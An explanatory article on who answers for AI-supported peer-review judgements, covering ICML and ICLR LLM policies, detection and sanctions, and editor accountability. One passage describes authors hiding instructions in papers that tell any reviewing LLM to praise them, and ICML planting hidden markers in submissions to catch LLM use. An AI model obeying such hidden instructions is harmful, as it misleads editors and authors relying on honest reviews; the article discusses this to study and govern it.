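# Who answers for AI-supported judgements: reviewer, editor or committee

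## How a decision passes from reviewer to editor to committee, and where AI enters

Peer review is the assessment of scholarly work by others who know the field. Journals use it to choose articles, conferences to choose papers, and research funders to choose projects. Research ethics committees do something similar when they decide whether a study on human participants may go ahead. In most of these cases, the person who reads the work most closely does not make the decision. Reviewers advise, an editor or chair weighs the advice, and a committee or institution takes responsibility for the result.

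Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that read and write text, now contribute at several of these levels. In an AI-supported judgement, people issue the evaluation or decision, but an AI tool has contributed analysis, text, a score or a summary. When such a judgement is wrong, it can be hard to say who must explain and correct it, and much of the disagreement depends on who does what.

### Who recommends and who decides

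At a typical journal, two or three reviewers read the manuscript, and each sends the handling editor a report with a non-binding recommendation. The handling editor, who takes the manuscript through review, then makes the decision or, at larger journals, recommends one to an editor-in-chief. Editors may decide against the advice of every reviewer. An author can appeal, usually to the editor-in-chief. The Committee on Publication Ethics, a membership body for journals, will look into complaints about a journal's process but does not reverse its decisions. The decision letter carries an editor's name, while the reviewers normally stay anonymous. Some publishers, including Frontiers, print reviewers' names, but only on the articles they publish, so this doesn't tell rejected authors who reviewed their manuscripts.

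In computer science, conferences publish full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 submissions. Its 17,886 reviewers recommended outcomes to 1,728 area chairs, who are the equivalent of a journal's handling editors. Each area chair ran the discussion among reviewers and wrote a meta-review, which summarises the reviews and recommends a decision. Above them, 251 senior area chairs discussed borderline papers and tried to keep decisions consistent. Four program chairs, helped by the senior area chairs, made the final decisions in the main track. With about 6,000 papers each, the program chairs cannot have read most of them. They can overrule everyone below them, and the decision notice goes out in their name. A rejected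 author's usual remedy is to submit somewhere else.

Research funders often separate advice from decision more sharply. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a panel of outside scientists scores the applications, an advisory council gives a second opinion, and the director of the relevant institute decides what to fund. Applicants can see who sits on the panel but not who wrote the critiques of their application. The award notice carries the name of a grants officer who had no part in judging the science. Applicants can appeal over a flaw in the process, but not over a difference of scientific opinion. In August 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to have senior appointees review awards and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advice only.

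Ethics committees are the exception, because the committee itself decides. In the United States, one or two members of an institutional review board usually present a study, and then the board votes. Under federal rules, a single experienced member may approve certain low-risk studies, but only the full board may reject a study. University officials can block a study the board has approved but cannot approve one it has refused. The chair often signs the letter, although the board voted as a group.

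### What AI does along the way

Publishers run AI tools on manuscripts before any reviewer sees them. Elena Vicario, who directs research integrity at Frontiers, lists checks for image manipulation, plagiarism, odd citation patterns and signs of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fabricated articles. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Peer Review in the Era of AI* (2025) also lists flagging submissions outside a journal's scope and suggesting reviewers. Practice varies, though. One editor who replied to Vicario's article complained that editors may not use AI even to check reference formatting.

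Large conferences have long used software to match papers to reviewers. It compares the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers, scores every pair, and looks for the assignment with the highest total score that leaves nobody overloaded. People rarely mention this step when they argue about responsibility, although a bad match may cause a review to go wrong.

Reviewers use LLMs for tasks ranging from correcting grammar to supplying the criticism. ICML 2026 banned LLMs entirely for some reviewers and put others under a permissive policy, which let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review but not to evaluate the paper. Kim and colleagues surveyed the participants afterwards. Among reviewers who had used an LLM, 73.8% had polished their own text with it and 66.5% had used it to understand the paper. Under the permissive policy, 40.7% of reviewers had used an LLM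 to check technical correctness, which the policy did not mention, and 14.8% had used one to identify strengths or weaknesses, which it prohibited.

Area chairs used LLMs almost as often as reviewers did, but for different work. Of the 160 who answered Kim and colleagues' survey, 75 had used one, and 72 of those described how. Nearly half of the 72, or about one in five of all the area chairs who answered, used an LLM to pull together the views in the reviews. A similar number used one to polish their writing. Only four of the 72 (5.6%) used one to draft parts of a meta-review. ICML had given its reviewers detailed rules on LLMs but its area chairs no specific guidance. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) now covers both groups. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who writes or edits a review or meta-review with an LLM to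 disclose it and also submit their own original assessment.

Letting reviewers use LLMs apparently makes little difference, on average, to what gets accepted. Kim and colleagues took the papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the LLM ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of these, against 26.5% of the papers that stayed under the permissive policy. But many reviewers ignored their policy, and the average could hide mistakes in both directions. For area chairs, the evidence is weaker but more suggestive of an effect. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found that meta-reviews with signs of LLM help were more likely to recommend acceptance than human-written ones at the same reviewer scores. Meta-reviews that an LLM wrote alone were harsher, so the area chairs do not seem to have simply handed over the decision. It may just be that more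 lenient area chairs are also more likely to use LLMs.

Sometimes the institution itself introduces the AI. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe how the organisers of AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review. These reviews contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members and area chairs could consult them when choosing which papers went on to a second round. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. NeurIPS, a third large AI conference, built an LLM into its reviewing platform for a 2026 experiment that logs every exchange between reviewer and model. It forbids reviewers and chairs to share anything about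 a submission with an LLM it has not approved.

Funders have moved more cautiously. The NIH has barred its reviewers from using generative AI on applications since 2023. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has tried screening health proposals with language models, which flag those that look unlikely to succeed. People check the flagged proposals before excluding any. Published work on AI in ethics committees consists mostly of proposals and small trials.

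### How common it is

The most quoted figure on AI use in peer review comes from Frontiers, which surveyed 1,645 active researchers in May and June 2025. In *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), it reported that 53% of reviewers use AI tools. News coverage often describes the sample as about 1,600 academics in 111 countries. The country count appears in a news summary, *More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review*, but Frontiers wrote only "worldwide" in its own announcement.

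The 53% needs some care because Frontiers' companion article, *AI in peer review* (2025), describes the same people as having "tried" AI during peer review, which is much weaker than using it regularly. Only around 19% used it to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument. Use ranged from 77% in China to 31% in North America, according to *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) from NISO, a standards organisation. NISO also reports that only 24% had used AI for peer review in 2024, which would mean that use doubled in a year. In the news summary, however, nearly a quarter of respondents had *increased* their use over the past year. Until someone reconciles the two, the doubling is not safe to repeat. Frontiers also has a commercial interest, since it offers reviewers its own AI platform. In a separate survey of physical scientists, IOP Publishing's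 *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), a smaller share, just over a third, had used generative AI to write or augment a review.

Surveys miss people who would rather not admit to it. Detection software avoids that problem and brings others. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a classifier from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. It sorted each review into one of five classes, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It put 15,899 reviews, or 21%, in the fully AI-generated class, and found some AI involvement in more than half. (Emi gives the total as 70,000 reviews, but those two numbers imply about 75,700.)

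To check the classifier, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of the human-written ones as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence against false alarms on purely human text, but not much help with reviews that an LLM wrote from a reviewer's rough notes, because the 2022 reviews would contain hardly any of them. Kim and colleagues cite tests of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which human-written reviews polished by an LLM were often labelled as LLM-written. So the 21% probably includes some reviewers who formed their own judgement, though nobody knows how many. For ICLR 2025, Sharma and colleagues estimated that 26.65% of reviews showed substantial LLM modification. They worked from word frequencies and counted any review with more than 15% LLM text, so their figure and Pangram's can't be used to show a trend.

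ICML 2026 is the only event that both methods covered. Of the surveyed reviewers under the complete ban, 22.5% admitted to using an LLM. Pangram's classifier labelled only about 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under that ban as human-written. The true rate of use under the ban may well lie between the rate reviewers admitted and the rate the classifier flagged.

Reviewers can use AI heavily and still review well. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. But even a reviewer with a lower error rate makes errors that someone has to deal with.

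### The missing control experiment

In a hypothetical case, a biology laboratory submits a paper to a journal, and one reviewer uploads the main text to an LLM and asks for a draft review. The draft includes the objection that the laboratory never ran a control experiment, meaning the same procedure without the treatment under test. The laboratory did run one, and the results are in the supplement, which the reviewer neither uploaded nor opened. The reviewer tidies up the draft and submits it. The handling editor uses an AI tool to summarise all the reviews, and the summary lists the supposedly missing control first. The editor recommends rejection. The journal's editorial committee has the summary and the recommendation in front of it and confirms the rejection.

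By the time the committee meets, the objection appears in the review, the summary and the editor's recommendation. All three trace back to one sentence from an LLM, although they look like agreement. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough, may have affected both the reviewer and the editor.

The reviewer may not have broken a rule by leaving the supplement unread. ICML's policy, for example, required reviewers to read the body of a paper but not necessarily the supplementary material, and it made them fully responsible for everything in their reviews. A reviewer under such a policy is allowed to skip the supplement, but cannot then safely assert that an experiment is missing.

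### Four things "responsible" can mean

When people ask who is responsible for a rejection, they may mean any of four things. One is role responsibility, the set of tasks that come with a position. For example, a handling editor has to read and weigh the reviews before deciding, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Accountability concerns what happens after a decision. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The editor is accountable if the laboratory appeals and the editor has to defend the rejection to an editor-in-chief who can reverse it and assign a new editor. The anonymous reviewer is not accountable in Bovens's sense if nobody ever asks them to explain their review,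 whatever the journal's policy calls them. Some conferences have begun to penalise reviewers, which meets at least the consequences part of his definition.

A person is blameworthy if they deserve censure for a fault, which usually requires that they had some control over what happened and some knowledge of it. A reviewer who knew that the LLM had never been given the supplement, but passed the claim on anyway, is to blame. A committee member whose file gave no hint of a problem is much less to blame, though they may still have to account for their vote.

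Liability is a legal duty to pay or to put something right, and it can exist without blame. An employer generally has to pay for damage that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the managers did nothing wrong. A mistaken rejection will seldom lead to liability, but an ethics approval that ends with an injured participant is more likely to.

### Many hands, and what each of them feels

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty in this case the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to what a government does, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. A common answer is to blame whoever is at the top, and another is to blame the group as a whole. Thompson was dissatisfied with both, because the person at the top may have known nothing and blaming the group tends to let every member off. Thompson preferred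 to ask of each person whether the outcome depended on what they did or failed to do, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. That test implicates several people in the running case, because the rejection would probably not have happened if the reviewer, the editor or any committee member had opened the supplement. AI makes it harder to judge whether ignorance is an excuse, and some philosophers think it can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

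Bovens set out four ways to assign accountability when an organisation has done something wrong: to the organisation itself, to the person at the top on behalf of everyone, to every member equally for the whole, or to each member for their own contribution. Much of the argument over AI in peer review is about which of these to choose, though people seldom say so.

Diffusion of responsibility, a related idea from psychology, is easily confused with the problem of many hands. That problem is an outsider's difficulty in working out, after the event, who should answer for it. Diffusion happens beforehand, when each person involved feels less of a duty to act because others could act too. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, where one speaker, in fact a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it,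 85% sought help before the voice cut off, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening.

An emergency heard over an intercom is very different from editorial work, and the students, unlike reviewers and editors, had no assigned roles. Still, the same thing could happen to the paper with the missing control. The reviewer assumes that an editor will catch anything serious. The editor assumes that a reviewer who alleges a missing experiment has looked for it, and the committee assumes that both of them have looked.

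## The view that the reviewer answers for the report

The obvious person to answer for a bad review is the reviewer who wrote it. The reviewer agreed to review the paper, decided whether to use an LLM, and knows what they entered and what it produced. If the output includes a claim that an experiment is missing, the reviewer already has the paper open and can check, whereas an editor first has to suspect that the claim needs checking. Editors also choose reviewers who know things the editors don't, so an editor will often miss a subtle mistake in a review, whether a person or an LLM made it.

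Another argument for this view is about incentives. If reviewers could blame the software for a false claim, the easiest way to review would be to paste in the paper and send off whatever came back. Making them answer for every sentence removes that excuse, and nobody has to establish whether an LLM was involved. A reviewer who wrongly reports that an experiment is missing has told the editor something false, whether they made the mistake themselves or copied it from an LLM, and they could have found out by checking the paper. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper about AI-assisted judgements, bases a reviewer's accountability on whether they understand the judgements in the report and can defend them.

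Many reviewers accept this view. When Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML's reviewers and chairs, many proposed holding people responsible for what they submit instead of policing how they wrote it. Of the reviewers who had used an LLM, 82.6% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews, but about one in six had doubts about something they had already submitted. Kim and colleagues did not ask reviewers who had avoided LLMs the same question, so it's hard to know whether LLMs caused these doubts.

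### What the rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that most medical journals follow. Section V.B of the January 2026 version, *Use of AI by Reviewers*, requires reviewers to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI. They must also keep the manuscript confidential, which may rule out uploading it. They should disclose any use of AI to the journal and ensure that the review is appropriate and valid. This last duty comes closest to the view that the reviewer answers for the report, but the section uses "should" for it and "must" for the first two duties, and sets no penalty for breaching any of them.

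Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected the policies of 48 leading medical journals and 63 AI conferences in May 2026. Of the journals, 28 prohibited reviewers from using AI and 18 allowed some uses, though 15 of those 18 barred uploading the manuscript. Only 13 of the conferences had a ban, while 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. A ban can serve a purpose even if reviewers answer for their reports, because a reviewer who corrects every error in an LLM's draft may still have leaked an unpublished manuscript to get it.

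The fullest statement of the view may come from QIP, a quantum information conference. Its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* lets reviewers use AI assistance but makes them fully responsible for everything they submit, including scores and individual claims. They must also verify any AI analysis they rely on.

For its 2026 conference, ICLR required anyone who used an LLM to disclose it, and held authors and reviewers ultimately responsible for what they submitted. If an LLM put a falsehood into a review, the reviewer would bear the consequences, and the same applied to area chairs and their meta-reviews. The program chairs also considered the case of an author who hides an instruction in a paper telling any LLM to praise it, and a reviewer whose LLM follows it. ICLR would treat this as collusion and hold both people accountable. The reviewer might never have seen the instruction, but would be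 at fault for letting an LLM write the review.

ICML also held its 2026 reviewers fully responsible for their reviews, under both its complete ban on LLM use (Policy A) and its permissive policy (Policy B). Hallucinated content could lead to disciplinary action, and low-quality reviews could lead to penalties.

### How ICML enforced its ban

ICML had two policies because its reviewers disagreed. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report a survey of past reviewers in which about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed LLMs, though only 74 of the 500 people asked replied. So reviewers stated a preference, and authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers if they were willing to review under it too. About half of the reviewers were happy with either policy, and the organisers assigned them to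 one. On the review form, each reviewer affirmed to ICML that they had followed their assigned policy and understood that a breach could get their own papers rejected.

To detect breaches, ICML put a hidden marker in the submission files that could show up in a review if the reviewer had given the file to an LLM. A person then checked every flagged review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (March 2026), reports that 506 reviewers under Policy A had broken the rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The chairs deleted those reviews. For 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews, the chairs also deleted the rest of their reviews and removed them from the pool.

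Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, that is, authors whom a submission had put forward to review other papers in return for its own reviews. ICML rejected the 497 papers that these people had been put forward for, about 2% of all submissions. Some of them already had a full set of reviews. (The first version of the announcement counted all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and the chairs corrected it eight days later.)

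The stated error rate of 0.0001 is the chance that the check would wrongly flag even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A, before anyone looked at them by hand, not the chance that a given accusation is wrong. So it seems very unlikely that ICML punished anyone who had not used an LLM.

ICML's check missed most of the Policy A reviewers who had used an LLM. By Kim and colleagues' figures, about 63% of reviewers were under Policy A, so the 506 who were caught make up between 4% and 5% of that group. In a survey that left out reviewers ICML had already caught, 22.5% of Policy A reviewers admitted to using an LLM. If the respondents were roughly typical, about one rule-breaker in six faced a penalty. Agarwal and colleagues expected something like this and warned that their check might catch only the most careless uses.

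### ICLR's alternative

ICLR handled the same problem differently, across more than 75,000 reviews. According to its retrospective on the 2026 conference, it ran two LLM detectors on every review and emailed the area chair if both classed the review as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs considered this when deciding whether to mark the review as low-quality, much as they would if a review were suspiciously short. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool.

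The program chairs said they did not penalise LLM use as such because detectors make mistakes and because they did not want to punish someone whose judgements were sound but who had used an LLM to write them up. They had threatened harsher measures in November 2025, when ICLR announced that reviewers could have their own papers rejected for very poor reviews with false claims or invented references. Even then, detectors would only help to find the reviews, and area chairs would have to judge them.

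ICLR's approach fits this view much better than ICML's, because it makes reviewers answer for the quality of what they wrote. But it depends on area chairs having the time and knowledge to tell a false claim from a true one, and ICLR's retrospective doesn't give figures for how many reviews they marked down or how often they were right. It would also be far harder to prove that 506 people had exercised poor judgement than to prove, as ICML could, that they had broken a rule.

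### Asking reviewers to disclose

Disclosure is supposed to make this easier, because if a reviewer reports that an LLM helped check the statistics, the area chair knows where to look. But it relies on people reporting something that may count against them. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 48,000 employees, across many kinds of work, in which over half had concealed their use of AI.

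One response is to make it easier for reviewers to be honest about using AI. *Beyond Detection* (2026) proposes a short checklist of activities, such as "grammar/tone" or "outline". Reviewers would not have to name the tool or hand over prompts, and early-career reviewers would have a safe way to ask what is allowed. If a review turned out to be unreliable, the venue might ask for a revision, add another reviewer or give the review less weight.

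ICLR's newer policy, by contrast, requires reviewers who use an LLM to submit their exchanges with it as well as their original assessment. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between that assessment and the final review as misrepresentation, and may reject all of the reviewer's papers. Senior area chairs and program chairs can see the assessment, but authors can't. In principle, this shows the chairs what the reviewer thought before the LLM influenced them. However, the policy does nothing about reviewers who don't disclose that they used an LLM, and it gives careful users a lot of extra paperwork.

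It is still uncertain whether any of these rules work. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the literature, finds much better evidence that AI policies have spread than that they are effective. In one comparison it covers, detected AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. The ICML experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned some reviewers to Policy A or B at random. Pangram's classifier labelled 48.2% of a sample of reviews from the Policy A group as human-written, against 35.4% from the Policy B group. So a ban seems to change what reviewers do, even if many ignore it.

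### What the sanctions punished

None of ICML's 497 rejections depended on whether the reviewer had done a bad job. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly made no judgement about the quality of the reviews they deleted or about the reviewers' intentions, so some of those reviews may have been the best their papers received.

The same check also flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, nearly twice the rate under Policy A. ICML took no action on the flagged Policy B reviews because that policy let reviewers give the paper to an LLM and polish their text with one, so a flag did not prove a breach. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 1,920 of the reviewers who had accepted either policy were assigned one at random. Two of them under different policies could have used the same LLM in the same way, and only the one under Policy A would have risked losing a paper.

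The organisers reply that the offence was breaking a promise. The reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. Peer review depends on trust, and the chairs hoped that strong action would remind people of it. In *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had overwhelmingly supported the move because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text with no effort.

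This is a fairly convincing defence of the penalty. People who could have chosen Policy B but chose or accepted the ban have little to complain about when the organisers enforce it. (The choice was not always free, since a student whose co-authors insisted on Policy A for their joint paper had to accept it as a reviewer too.) But this defence justifies punishing people for a broken promise, and someone can break a promise about tools and still review well. The announcement describes the exercise as aimed at one kind of failing among many.

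*Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a blog post by someone who reviewed under Policy B and won an award for it, describes one of those other failings. The author's own paper received a review listing more than twenty weaknesses, several of them factually wrong, with the lowest possible score and the highest possible confidence. The author suspects an LLM but has no proof, and argues that conferences should remove reviewers who keep producing such reviews, with or without an LLM. Invented weaknesses do the same damage whether a person or an LLM invents them. The post gives only one side of a dispute over a rejected paper, but its argument doesn't depend on who was right about that paper.

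Other critics think the reviewer is the wrong target. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure". She was talking about NeurIPS, which adopted a similar check. In Theory of Computing Report's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026), machine learning researcher Ben Recht argues more broadly that ICML was enforcing an arbitrary rule without addressing the workload that drives people to LLMs or the question of what peer review is for.

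The workload complaint has some force. ICML required many authors to review and aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers, with no option to take fewer. ICLR's reviewers had two weeks to review five papers, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). In ICML's survey, people who admitted to doubtful uses of LLMs often mentioned being overwhelmed. These reviewers had less control than the phrase "chose to use a tool" suggests. Overwork might excuse a thin or late review, but it is a poor excuse for claiming without checking that an experiment is missing, because a reviewer who has no time to check can leave the claim out.

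### Co-authors who reviewed nothing

The penalties also affected co-authors who had no part in the reviews. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, if a reviewer neglects their duties, the conference may reject every paper they co-authored, regardless of merit. Co-authors could do little to prevent this, because ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer, who also had to keep the papers under review confidential. However, ICML encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor to oversee them, so some senior co-authors may have been able to supervise the reviewing.

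The organisers justify this by reciprocity. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe reviewing as something authors give back for the service they receive. Each paper takes up several people's time, so its authors owe a review in return. If the reviewer they put forward cheats, they have not met that obligation. The announcement also warns group leaders that they could lose all their papers over abuse they knew nothing about, and urges them to supervise their co-authors closely. This warning mainly concerns misconduct by authors, such as submitting careless AI-generated papers, but the same reasoning applies to misconduct by reviewers.

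The penalty may well work as a deterrent. But for the co-authors it is closer to liability than to blame, since they are penalised for something they neither did nor knew about. It was also uneven, because the other 108 reviewers ICML caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost their reviews but no papers.

### An anonymous adviser

At ICML, authors don't know who reviewed their paper, and the rules forbid them to find out. ICLR's reviewers were anonymous too, until someone leaked many of their identities midway through the discussion period. It sounds odd to say that a reviewer answers for a report if the people it harms can't know who wrote it.

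Anonymous reviewers can still face questions. ICML let authors reply in writing to each review, then let the reviewer respond and the authors follow up, with up to 5,000 characters each time. Reviewers also had to explain their final recommendation in a statement visible to the authors. The program chairs, who know everyone's name, can impose penalties and may give a list of offenders to other conferences or journals that ask for it. This process meets most of Bovens's requirements, but the authors ask the questions and the chairs impose the consequences. Some reformers propose signed reviews, which would let authors know who is answering them.

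Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, describes handling 16 papers, one of which ICML rejected because its reviewer had breached policy. Area chairs were not told which policy applied to which paper, so Mao could not have enforced the policies.

Reviewers also only advise, which limits the view but doesn't refute it. A reviewer can answer for the truth of what they told the area chair and for how confident they claimed to be, but not for how much weight the area chair gave their advice.

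### The missing control under these rules

The reviewer who reported the missing control would be at fault under each of these rules, but for different reasons. Under Policy A, using an LLM was a breach, however good the review was. Under Policy B, the reviewer could have uploaded the paper to an LLM with suitable privacy protections, but not asked it to draft the review. ICLR's rules for 2026 required the reviewer to disclose the use of the LLM and accept the consequences of any falsehood. At a journal that follows ICMJE, the reviewer should have checked the supplement to make sure that the objection was valid.

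This reviewer would be hard to catch by looking for LLM use, because they tidied up the draft and two detectors might not agree that it was entirely LLM-generated. But the laboratory can point to the page of the supplement that shows the results. ICLR similarly asked authors to send area chairs a confidential message with evidence against any review full of false claims. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a real case from that conference, in which a review insisted that key information was missing although the submission contained it. The authors eventually withdrew the submission.

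It also matters when the mistake is found. ICML announced its deletions six weeks before it sent out decisions, which gave area chairs a chance to find other reviewers. In the laboratory's case, nobody notices the mistake until the committee has confirmed the rejection. An honest reviewer could still withdraw the objection and explain how it got into the report, and a journal could stop using a dishonest one. But the reviewer cannot reopen the decision, and the editor's AI summary will keep listing the control as missing until someone corrects it.

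## The view that the editor answers for the decision

The laboratory with the supposedly missing control needs someone to reopen its file, and at a journal that is normally an editor's job. Reviewers only advise. The editor chooses them, can overrule them or ask for another opinion, and writes the letter that gives the reasons for the decision. If the authors appeal, the editor either reconsiders the decision or has to defend it to an editor-in-chief. Since the editor has all of these powers, it would be odd to hold somebody else responsible for the outcome.

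The editor also knows what all the reviewers thought, while reviewers usually write without seeing each other's reports. Only one reviewer reported that the control was missing, which is at least a hint that the claim needs checking.

Another argument for this view is that an editor who could blame the reviewers for a bad decision would have an incentive to add up their scores and forward the result, which doesn't require an editor. Reviewers are also usually anonymous, so the editor is often the only person the authors can write to.

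Holding the editor responsible does not excuse the reviewer. The main disagreement is about an editor who reasonably trusts a false report. People who hold the reviewer responsible would say that the reviewer misled the editor and should do the explaining. People who hold the editor responsible can agree that the editor did nothing wrong, but they would still expect the editor to explain the decision to the authors and correct it. Their view is therefore mainly about accountability in Bovens's sense, and it is much easier to defend in that form than as a claim that the editor always deserves the blame.

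### What the rules ask of editors

Medical journals have put this view in writing. Under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal has no obligation to follow its reviewers' recommendations, and the editor is "ultimately responsible for the selection of all its content". The editor must also ensure that reviewers have all the relevant material, including supplements, and that their comments are properly assessed in light of their declared interests. Reviewers owe the journal confidentiality, prompt work and honest comments, but ICMJE gives them no responsibility for the outcome. ICMJE also tells journals to state their appeals process clearly, and the Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* lists setting up a procedure for reconsidering decisions among an editor's duties.

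Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, applies the same idea to AI. Its *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, hold editors "fully responsible and accountable" for the editorial process, the final decision and how they communicate it to authors. Editors can use the AI tools inside Elsevier's own systems to find reviewers, check whether a manuscript fits the journal and detect duplicate submissions. Outside those systems, they may use only private AI tools, meaning ones that don't retain or learn from what people enter. Editors may use these for tasks such as polishing a decision letter, but may not upload any part of a manuscript.

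Elsevier used to be stricter. An *AI Statement* in George Fox University's repository, condensed from an earlier Elsevier policy, bars editors from using generative AI to evaluate manuscripts and from uploading their letters, even to improve the language. Its sentence on responsibility is nearly identical to the current one. Elsevier has let editors do more with AI without changing what they are responsible for, which makes sense if responsibility comes with the decision and not with the choice of tool.

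The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), by contrast, separated involvement in a decision from accountability for it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021), a discussion document and not formal policy, it recommended that an editor be directly involved in every acceptance or rejection, so that no AI tool decides alone. But it held the publisher accountable for editorial decisions, whether an editor or an AI tool had made them, though its advice to authors named the journal and the publisher together. COPE also wanted authors to know which steps a journal had automated, and to have the same route of appeal whether or not AI had influenced the decision.

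That document predates ChatGPT, and COPE has not replaced it with anything as specific. In the summer of 2026 COPE issued a new Code of Conduct for its members and a set of Core Principles. Natalie Ridgway, its executive officer, explained in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) that COPE left out a separate provision on AI partly on purpose, because AI tools change so quickly that specific references could have been out of date by publication, and because journals differ in how open they are to the tools. COPE expects general principles such as transparency and accountability to cover the subject, with more detailed guidance where members need it. It has also appointed a vice chair to lead its work on AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) called for something firmer, urging COPE, publishers and funders to agree on expectations that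 editors and reviewers can apply.

Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2024), a group of bioethics editors, give a different sort of reason for keeping a person in charge. In *Editors’ Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies*, first published in 2023, they argue that their journals exist partly to build a community of people who think responsibly about ethics, and not only to produce publishable papers. They therefore see advantages in having a person who is morally responsible for a journal's content stand behind "all editorial decisions". They worry that newer kinds of journal without an editor-in-chief could lose this.

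In the statement, however, the editors claim "final responsibility" only for choosing reviewers and, together with authors, for editing the text. For the decision itself, they ask only that AI not be the sole basis and that editors be open with authors about using it. An editor who skims an AI summary, glances at the scores and agrees would meet the first condition.

### The gap around rejections

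ICMJE's newest guidance contains surprisingly little about whether editors answer for AI-supported decisions. In January 2026, ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). The opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, makes "humans" ultimately responsible for checking anything that AI helped to produce, without specifying which humans. Section V.C, *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, is mostly about getting authors to disclose their use of AI and keeping manuscripts out of systems that might leak them. It holds editors responsible for the accuracy of AI-generated extras, such as podcasts and patient summaries, but has no matching sentence about an AI summary that leads to a wrongful rejection.

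Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, likewise introduces Elsevier's new policy almost entirely as guidance for authors.

ICMJE's general rule about the editor still applies, but editors' responsibility has traditionally covered what they publish. An early COPE Code of Conduct made them responsible for "everything published in their journals", which leaves out papers they wrongly reject. Readers can complain about a bad article, but usually only the authors notice a bad rejection. Some journals name the handling editor on each article, but this also covers only accepted papers.

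ICMJE says journals should keep the reviews and correspondence for a published article for at least three years, in case questions arise. For a rejected manuscript, it considers deleting the journal's copies best practice unless local regulations require otherwise. Deletion protects the authors' unpublished work, but it could make it harder to establish later what information the editor, or the editor's AI tool, had.

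ICMJE's new section would help a rejected author by asking editors, as well as authors, to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. Zhou and Soulière (2025), in *From Detection to Disclosure*, make the same request of publishers that use AI to suggest reviewers. (Soulière also drafted COPE's 2021 document.) If the editor disclosed in the decision letter that an LLM had summarised the reviews, the rejected author would have a reason to ask whether the editor had read them. But ICMJE doesn't specify whom the editor should tell.

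### What area chairs do with their discretion

The case for holding editors responsible assumes that they weigh the reviews. Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026), in *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs for ICLR and found that some do this far more than others. Fourteen tended to review the papers themselves and argue for promising ones. Others saw themselves more as judges, were reluctant to read papers or offer an opinion, and went with the consensus or with whichever argument convinced them. Some spent about ten minutes on a paper, while others spent from 45 minutes to several hours.

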